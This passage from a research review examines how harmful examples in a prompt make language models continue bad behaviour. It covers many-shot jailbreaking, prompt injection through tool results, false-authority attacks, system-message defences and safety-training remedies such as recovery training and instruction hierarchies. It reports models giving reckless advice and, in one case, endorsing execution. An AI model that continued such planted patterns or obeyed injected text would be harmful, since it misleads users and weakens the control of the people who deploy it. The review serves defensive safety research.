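Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts much of what they found, without any special theory of examples. A model that follows instructions will continue the advice it is asked to continue, whether that advice is good or bad.

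This explanation applies less directly to plain examples. They come with no request, so the model would have to infer from the layout that the user wants more of the same. Some models seem to do this. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment by Berczi and colleagues reported that Llama sometimes commented on the pattern instead of adopting the character. One of the researchers replied that they had seen this too, that models recognise the user's intent, and that the effect in prompts is "largely role-play".

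Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a difference between role-play and emergent misalignment in models' activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Prompts and examples that made the model speak as a historical figure changed its answers but left the classifiers' scores almost unchanged.

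These results fit the view that examples lead the model to put on a performance that it could drop. But the examples were biographical facts, and nobody has applied the same test to a prompt full of reckless advice. Fine-tuning the model to play a historical figure also moved that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, so the content of the training data mattered as well as whether the model was prompted or trained.

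Liu and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the misaligned replies in GPT-OSS-20B. They found a direction in the model's activations that responded strongly to harmful text combined with a request to continue, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Misaligned replies fell from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but pushing in random directions gave rates from 6% to 22%. The direction therefore appears to accompany the behaviour without causing it, and the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

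### Whose message contains the text

A conversation also marks where each piece of text came from. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in tool results, messages that carry the output of a program the model has called, without changing the words or their order. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 on 35 new questions, with and without the request to continue, and collected 105 replies for each combination.

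| Model and topic | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, with request | Tool results, no request | Tool results, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the harmful pattern whether the text was presented as its own earlier turns or as tool results. Grok continued it from its own turns but almost never from tool results. Asked how society should treat criminals, Grok called for immediate execution when the harmful text was in its own turns. When the text was in tool results, Grok declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation.

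To measure the effect of the source, Liu and colleagues subtracted the rise the request caused for tool results from the rise it caused for assistant turns. The difference was 34.3 points for Grok on finance and 17.1 on sports, compared with 2.9 and 0 for Gemini. The Grok differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.094 and 0.063), but human labels on a small sample showed the same split between the models. The automatic judge also seemed too lenient, since a person labeled all 11 sampled Gemini replies to the request as misaligned and the judge flagged only 2.

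Other models vary in how they represent the source of a message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations for identical text in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for text in the assistant's turn were clearly different from those for the same text in the other roles. When the researchers swapped a small part of the activations that distinguish the roles, models could mistake a user's message for their own. The study doesn't cover Gemini or Grok, but it makes a real difference between those two more plausible.

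The low rates without a request fit poorly with the Bayesian explanation. Eight harmful answers in the assistant's own turns should be strong evidence that the assistant gives harmful answers, yet at most 4.8% of Gemini's replies were misaligned. In a separate test on the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned replies 53% to 68% of the time after plain examples that ended with an empty space for a response. If Gemini's replies depended only on evidence about the assistant, harmful answers in what appeared to be its own turns should have had at least as strong an effect as the plain examples. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and a longer history might have had more effect, as it did on Claude 2.0's refusals.

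### Models that resist, and prompts that are too long

Most of the other models Liu and colleagues tested showed little or no gap between examples and documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies with either. Grok gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time after examples of bad financial advice and 12.5% after examples of false beliefs, but never after documents. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% on false beliefs and 1.6% on finance.

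Those zeros come from a small screening test with 32 replies per condition. If a model's true rate were 9% and the replies were independent, the chance of seeing none in 32 would be 0.91³², or about 5%. The test therefore rules out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not one the size of Kimi's. It also used plain examples, so it doesn't show whether these models would obey an explicit request to continue.

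Newer models may have learned not to continue a bad pattern. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue misaligned actions already in the conversation. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Release date predicted a model's performance better than size did.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because several older open-weight models also resisted. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen and Mistral models between 8 and 128 examples and found that the examples had no consistent advantage over documents. Many of the models refused or became incoherent. Qwen2.5-14B gave no misaligned replies after eight examples, although Sturgeon and colleagues measured a rate of 12.6% in a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice. If reading examples were equivalent to training on them, the prompt might have produced some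 misaligned replies too, but eight examples are very few compared with the thousands in a typical fine-tuning set. Even with fine-tuning, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models.

The effect on Gemini sometimes weakened as examples were added. With financial advice, about 40% of its coherent replies were misaligned after 2, 4 or 8 examples. The rate fell to 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common. The rate for false beliefs did not clearly decline, at 14.3% after 8 examples and 12.7% after 64. The test used only one collection of examples per topic, so the fall could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. The finance result is the opposite of many-shot jailbreaking, in which longer runs of examples made Claude 2.0 more compliant. The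 two effects may have different causes, or reckless advice may be easier for a model to detect when there are many examples of it.

### A system message that cancels the effect

Applications often look up documents and add them to the prompt, and some of those documents may be harmful. Liu and colleagues imitated this by retrieving eight documents for each question about finance or sports from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. They presented the same eight to Gemini either as evidence or as behaviour to follow. Gemini's answers were unsafe 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports when the documents were presented as evidence, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when they were presented as behaviour to follow. Most of the unsafe answers were bad advice on the same topic as the documents. On the full set of 64 questions, the finance documents led to misaligned replies 4.5%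 of the time, which was not a statistically significant increase.

The researchers then tested a defence. They wrote two kinds of attack that told Gemini to continue harmful text, one directly and one with a false claim of authority. They sent each attack twice with the same user message. The second time, they added a system message, which ranks above the user's, saying the text was untrusted evidence.

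| Attack and topic | Misaligned without system message | Misaligned with system message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, finance | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Direct, sports | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| False authority, finance | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| False authority, sports | 56.2% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 105 replies, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. With the defence, Gemini could still use the text as information. In a separate check, it had to find a code that appeared only in the untrusted text, and it succeeded in all 64 attempts under every defended condition. Without a defence, one attack cut its successes to 15 out of 64.

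A short piece of text countered a prompt full of harmful examples, as the warning did for Claude 2.0. But the system message both described the text as evidence and carried more authority than the attacker's instruction. Placing the same words in the user's message would show how much of the protection came from the description alone. Liu and colleagues tested the defence only on Gemini and only against fixed attacks, so an attacker who revised the prompt after each failure might still get past it.

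## Whether safety training should target demonstrations

Safety training changes a model's weights, so it applies to every prompt, unlike a system message, which someone has to add. Researchers disagree about what that training should cover. Some argue that developers should train models on the attack itself, by showing them long runs of harmful examples followed by a refusal. Sceptics reply that this only delays failure, because the model still learns from the examples in the prompt and a longer prompt will still work. Others want to teach more general skills, such as stopping partway through a harmful reply or taking the source of each message into account, hoping this will also make models resist harmful examples.

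Training on the attack worked better in later experiments than in the first ones, though mostly at prompt lengths the training had covered. The more general methods work well against other attacks, but those results may not carry over to many-shot prompts.

### Where safety training doesn't reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. The first is mismatched generalisation, in which models gain abilities that safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining uses a larger and more varied collection of text. For example, large models can read text in unusual encodings, but their developers had probably never trained them to refuse encoded requests. The second is competition between objectives. Models learn to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

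Wei and colleagues built attacks based on both ideas and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger won't achieve this by itself. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about newer models, whose safety training may overfit to the attacks it contains.

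These tests didn't include invented assistant turns, because the attacker could not alter the message history. But both ideas also apply to many-shot prompts, and they lead to different predictions about training. A prompt with 200 examples of compliance probably looked unlike anything in the safety data of 2023, when long prompts were new. If that mismatch is the whole problem, adding such prompts to the data should solve it. If the problem is that the model's tendency to continue patterns competes with its tendency to refuse, a long enough pattern might still make it comply, even after training on similar prompts.

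### Training that raised the starting point

Anil and colleagues studied this in 2024 by tracking the three constants of their power law during training: the starting level C, the slope α and the floor K.

They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no many-shot prompts in the data. As training went on, C rose, which made a harmful reply less likely at any given number of examples. But α didn't fall, and K showed no significant change, so further examples kept lowering the loss as before. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text has it rising, which also fits the lower probability of harm.)

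Next they trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected safe replies to many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples, then tested the model on prompts with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples, and gave harmful replies a low score. Both methods raised C and left α roughly unchanged. The results were qualitatively the same when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the reinforcement-learning mix.

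The protection a higher C provides depends on how long a prompt can be. With α = 0.5 and K = 0, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach a given loss. The table uses invented values of C and a target loss of 0.5. It assumes 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in the longest prompts that Claude 2.0 received.

| C | Examples needed | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|
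| 8 | 256 | 87,000 tokens |
| 16 | 1,024 | 350,000 tokens |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1.4 million tokens |
| 64 | 16,384 | 5.6 million tokens |

A single doubling of C would be enough to prevent the attack on a model that can read only 200,000 tokens. After three doublings, the attack would still fit in the 10-million-token prompts that existed by the end of 2023. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for models with a limited prompt length, but they worry that attackers can combine examples with another jailbreak that lowers C again. At this slope, halving C cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter.

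The targeted fine-tuning also stopped examples of safe answers from making safe answers more likely, although harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely. The model may have lost useful in-context learning and kept the dangerous kind. The researchers favour a milder explanation, that the model had already learned what safe answers look like, so the examples added nothing new. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the model on a harmless task whose answers the fine-tuning didn't cover.

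### Training that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares an author with the 2024 study, included such a task and got a more encouraging result. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing, or answering politely after a run of insults. The others were ordinary conversations, plus a few number sequences for the model to continue, included to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

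Half of the attacks used the model's real labels for user and assistant. The other half put the invented dialogue inside one user message and marked the speakers with made-up labels, as an attacker might do if an application removed the real ones.

The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate when the prompt held as many examples as the researchers could reliably fit, which was 48 in most tests. A second judge, GPT-4, gave similar figures.

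| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% |

The slope also changed. In three of the four tests it ended flat or slightly reversed, so additional examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. In the fourth, which used harmful requests from the same source as the training data, the loss still fell, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the model would start giving the bad reply to these requests at around 256 examples.

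They found this somewhat reassuring because 256 examples would need about 32,000 tokens, and they put the model's limit at 8,192. But Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack is quite possible.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the change in slope, which did not occur in 2024, to the made-up labels. Without them, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. That would support the idea of mismatched generalisation, because the model generalised only when its training data was more varied. It would also fit the 2024 finding that new labels made the attack on Claude 2.0 slightly more effective.

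Prompt length may also explain why the results differ. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insults, and tested on 48. Their test attacks were no longer than the longest ones used in training, so the two results could both be right.

A flat line over 48 examples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss could still fall with more examples. In the "bounded" version of the power law, the loss hardly moves while n is much smaller than the constant n_c, whatever the value of α. If training raised n_c to 500 and left α at 0.5, with K at zero, the loss would fall by less than 5% over the first 48 examples and by 70% over 5,000. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the slope in the 2024 study stayed steady into the hundreds of examples.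 But the models in that study had not had the kind of training Ackerman and Panickssery used. They suggest that fine-tuning on longer attacks would fix the problem if it appeared.

The side effects were small. The researchers tested in-context learning with strings of 16 ones and zeros, each paired with a string of the words "evens" and "odds", and gave no instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Its ordinary conversation may have become slightly worse, since judges comparing replies side by side in long harmless chats preferred the original model's by more than two to one.

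In one variant, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the harmful replies in the examples, hoping it would learn to tell invented assistant turns from real ones. The slope flattened substantially, but they abandoned the method because it might have been teaching the model to produce the harmful replies.

At least one developer has used targeted training in a released model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta fine-tuned on safe replies that follow unsafe examples. Meta reports that this largely neutralised even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The results come from an internal benchmark and the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The final request in each prompt was also unrelated to the examples, which may have weakened the attack, as mismatched topics often did with Claude 2.0.

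Llama-3.1-8B is in the same family, yet it gave inappropriate replies to 44% of requests in the first row of the table above. Meta found that smaller models need a larger proportion of safety data, so the same training recipe may protect them less. It's hard to be sure because Meta doesn't report the small model's results on its many-shot benchmark.

### Models that already resist

Training that doesn't specifically target demonstrations may also change how a model responds to them. Dai and Patel found that preference optimisation stopped harmless demonstrations from making OLMo-3.1-32B more compliant with harmful requests. The coefficient for harmless examples, β₂, fell from +0.092 after supervised fine-tuning to −0.011 after preference optimisation, a value indistinguishable from zero. For a model that complies half the time, 63 more harmless examples would raise compliance to 59% with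 the first coefficient and lower it to 49% with the second.

But the final OLMo still complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew. The debate about the 2024 slope would require tracking β₁, the coefficient for harmful examples, through training. The change in β₂ can't substitute for it, because a model could learn that having answered questions about cooking is no reason to answer questions about weapons, and still treat fifty answers about weapons as a precedent.

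GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to examples of either kind, which makes it a better candidate for a model that has learned to resist them. Dai and Patel guess from its behaviour that OpenAI trained it against many-shot harmful examples.

OpenAI's training on which messages take priority may be a better explanation. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the company trained its gpt-oss models to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and its format guide ranks assistant messages below all three. A model that had learned this ranking might give little weight to invented assistant turns. Nobody has tested this explanation.

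Other recent models also resist plain harmful examples, and the reasons are just as unclear. Filters or reasoning before answering could protect a model without changing how it learns from examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* also found that a model that resists plain harmful examples may still be vulnerable to other few-shot prompts.

### Refusing after the first few words

Developers could try to fix a weakness that several attacks share, rather than adding one attack after another to the training data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment.

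The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁),

where h₁ is its first token. Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Say it cuts the probability of the first token to 0.001 and leaves the rest at 0.9. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.0009, but if anything puts the first token in place, the remainder follows 90% of the time.

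Several experiments suggest that real models are like this. Qi and colleagues took base models with no safety training and started their replies with the opening words of a refusal. This alone made most of the replies safe. The share of harmful replies from the base version of Llama 2 7B dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

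When the researchers began a reply with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. They attribute this to a lack of training in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write training data don't produce replies that begin by helping and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening to recover from.

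To supply that practice, Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training raised

P(r | x, first k tokens of h),

with k set to zero half the time and drawn evenly from 1 to 100 otherwise. Ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers kept its other behaviour stable.

After this training, harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. The training also helped against attacks it didn't contain. On one set of requests, strings optimised to break refusals succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

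Critics of targeted training hope for this kind of generalisation, but its relevance to many-shot prompts is uncertain. In those prompts, the harmful text is in earlier turns, so the model starts a new reply and could refuse in the first few words, where its safety training is strongest. Shallow alignment therefore doesn't explain why it fails to refuse. Recovery training would help only if it taught the model, more generally, that earlier harmful text in the assistant's voice is no reason to write more.

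*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow alignment to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. It recommends tying the recognition of harm to recovery at any point in a reply. The same tendency could plausibly extend to earlier turns, in which case shallow alignment and susceptibility to demonstrations would have a common cause.

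The depth of harmful text poses the same difficulty as the number of examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) extended harmful openings to 2,500 tokens, far beyond the 100 used in recovery training. A method for deeper alignment protected models only near the start. In one set of tests, an undefended model's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15%. Adding a new assistant turn after the harmful text restored refusal rates to at least 90% at every depth. Like the refusal that Chen and colleagues appended after each request, this changes the text just before the model answers and needs no additional training.

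*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the effect of safety training concentrated near one decision but moves that decision to a verdict written before the reply. The model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then the verdict, and only then replies. The effect of safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the verdict. When the researchers overwrote the verdict, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the verdict does control what follows. An assessment might help against many-shot prompts by making the model consider the examples before continuing them. However, the model also predicts the assessment from the same prompt, so a long run of examples could influence the verdict too.

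Safety training may also be shallow in the sense that it relies on few parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that trace most of a model's safety behaviour to a small number of components, such as 50 attention heads in Llama models. If refusal depends on so few components, a defence that only strengthens them might not change the heads that learn from examples.

### Respecting the source of a message

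Another general approach is to teach models who may tell them what to do. Developers call the ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages, and give an exact rule for resolving conflicts. Let B be the set of replies that the higher-ranking messages allow, and C the set that the next message asks for. The model keeps to

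B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B otherwise.

If a developer requires valid JSON, a format for structured data, and a user asks for a list of rivers, the model should return the list in JSON. If the user asks for a plain sentence with no JSON, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's formatting request.

The researchers trained GPT-5 mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks in which a lower-ranking message was meant to override a higher-ranking one. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them whenever they failed, and a short program checked whether the answer followed the higher-ranking instruction. The trained model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

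The training tasks excluded jailbreaks, because a program can't judge them reliably. Even so, when a system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies dropped from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but the model's win rate against the older o1 in conversation fell from 71% to 66%.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found similar transfer from training on even simpler conflicts between text-processing tasks. For example, a system message asks for one transformation of the user's text while the user asks for another. Preference optimisation on these conflicts improved two models' performance on four benchmarks with unfamiliar conflicts and left their general usefulness about the same.

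Many-shot prompts don't fit this framework neatly. The ranking that Guo and colleagues use has no place for assistant messages. More fundamentally, an example contains no instruction, so it adds no set C for the model to reject. For the hierarchy to help, a model would have to apply it to everything that influences its output, not just to instructions, and treat a scripted assistant turn as something an outsider may have written.

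Some models may already distinguish between sources. Grok 4.1 seemed to, as it continued harmful text from its own turns but almost never from tool results. This distinction would not protect against invented assistant turns, because the model would continue harmful text from those as it does from its own.

Progress on one kind of conflict may not carry over to another. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested conflicts between system and user messages separately from conflicts between users and tool outputs, and found that robustness was uneven across leading models. A model that reliably followed the system message over the user's could still follow a malicious instruction in a tool's output.

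A deeper obstacle is that models may not track sources well. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to predict a text's role from a model's activations, using identical text under different role labels. When a text's style and label disagreed, the activations mostly matched the style. The researchers infer that current defences recognise familiar attacks rather than distinguish sources. If they are right, training on the hierarchy could be another form of targeted training, with the same weakness on inputs unlike its training data.

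### Measurements that would decide it

A success rate at one prompt length can't show which of these positions is right. Suppose two models both have a loss of 9.24 on a harmful reply after 48 examples, which is a probability of about 0.0001. A test with 100 requests would almost certainly find no harmful replies from either. In the first model the loss follows 64/√n, where n is the number of examples, while in the second it stays at 9.24. After 4,096 examples, the probability of a harmful reply is 0.37 in the first model and still about 0.0001 in the second. Telling whether training has prevented harmful replies or only delayed them therefore requires measuring how the loss changes as examples are added, which can be done well before any harmful replies appear.

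Developers have to measure that slope on prompts much longer than those used in training, because a model with a large n_c looks fixed until the prompts get long enough. A fair test would be to train on prompts with up to 50 examples and test on prompts with several thousand. If the loss stayed level, the case against targeted training would be much weaker. If it began to fall past 50 examples, developers would know how much longer the training prompts need to be, and whether each extension adds a fixed amount of protection or a growing one.

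Tests should also include prompt formats left out of training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested on made-up labels, so their result can't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar arrangement. Researchers could exclude whole families of prompts from training, such as those that mix harmless and harmful examples or present the dialogue in another language, and then test the model on them. Failure on these but not on familiar formats would suggest mismatched generalisation.

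A defence's effect on harmless learning from examples is the easiest thing to overlook. The test with ones and zeros is a sound start because the model can't do it without examples, but it is very unlike anything a safety-trained model might refuse. A moderator who pastes in fifty correctly labelled abusive comments, for example, needs the model to learn from harmful text. A defence that trained models to disregard every run of unpleasant examples would pass the test with ones and zeros but stop the model from learning from the moderator's comments.

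These experiments do not compare targeted training with general training. That comparison would need three copies of one open model, each given the same amount of additional training. One copy would train on many-shot attacks, another on recovering from harmful openings, and the third on conflicts between message sources. All three would then be tested on the same long many-shot prompts and the same harmless tasks. If attack success did not rise with the number of demonstrations for either the second or third copy, that would be strong evidence for general training, since neither would have trained on many-shot attacks. If only the first copy improved, developers would have good reason to keep demonstrations in their safety data.
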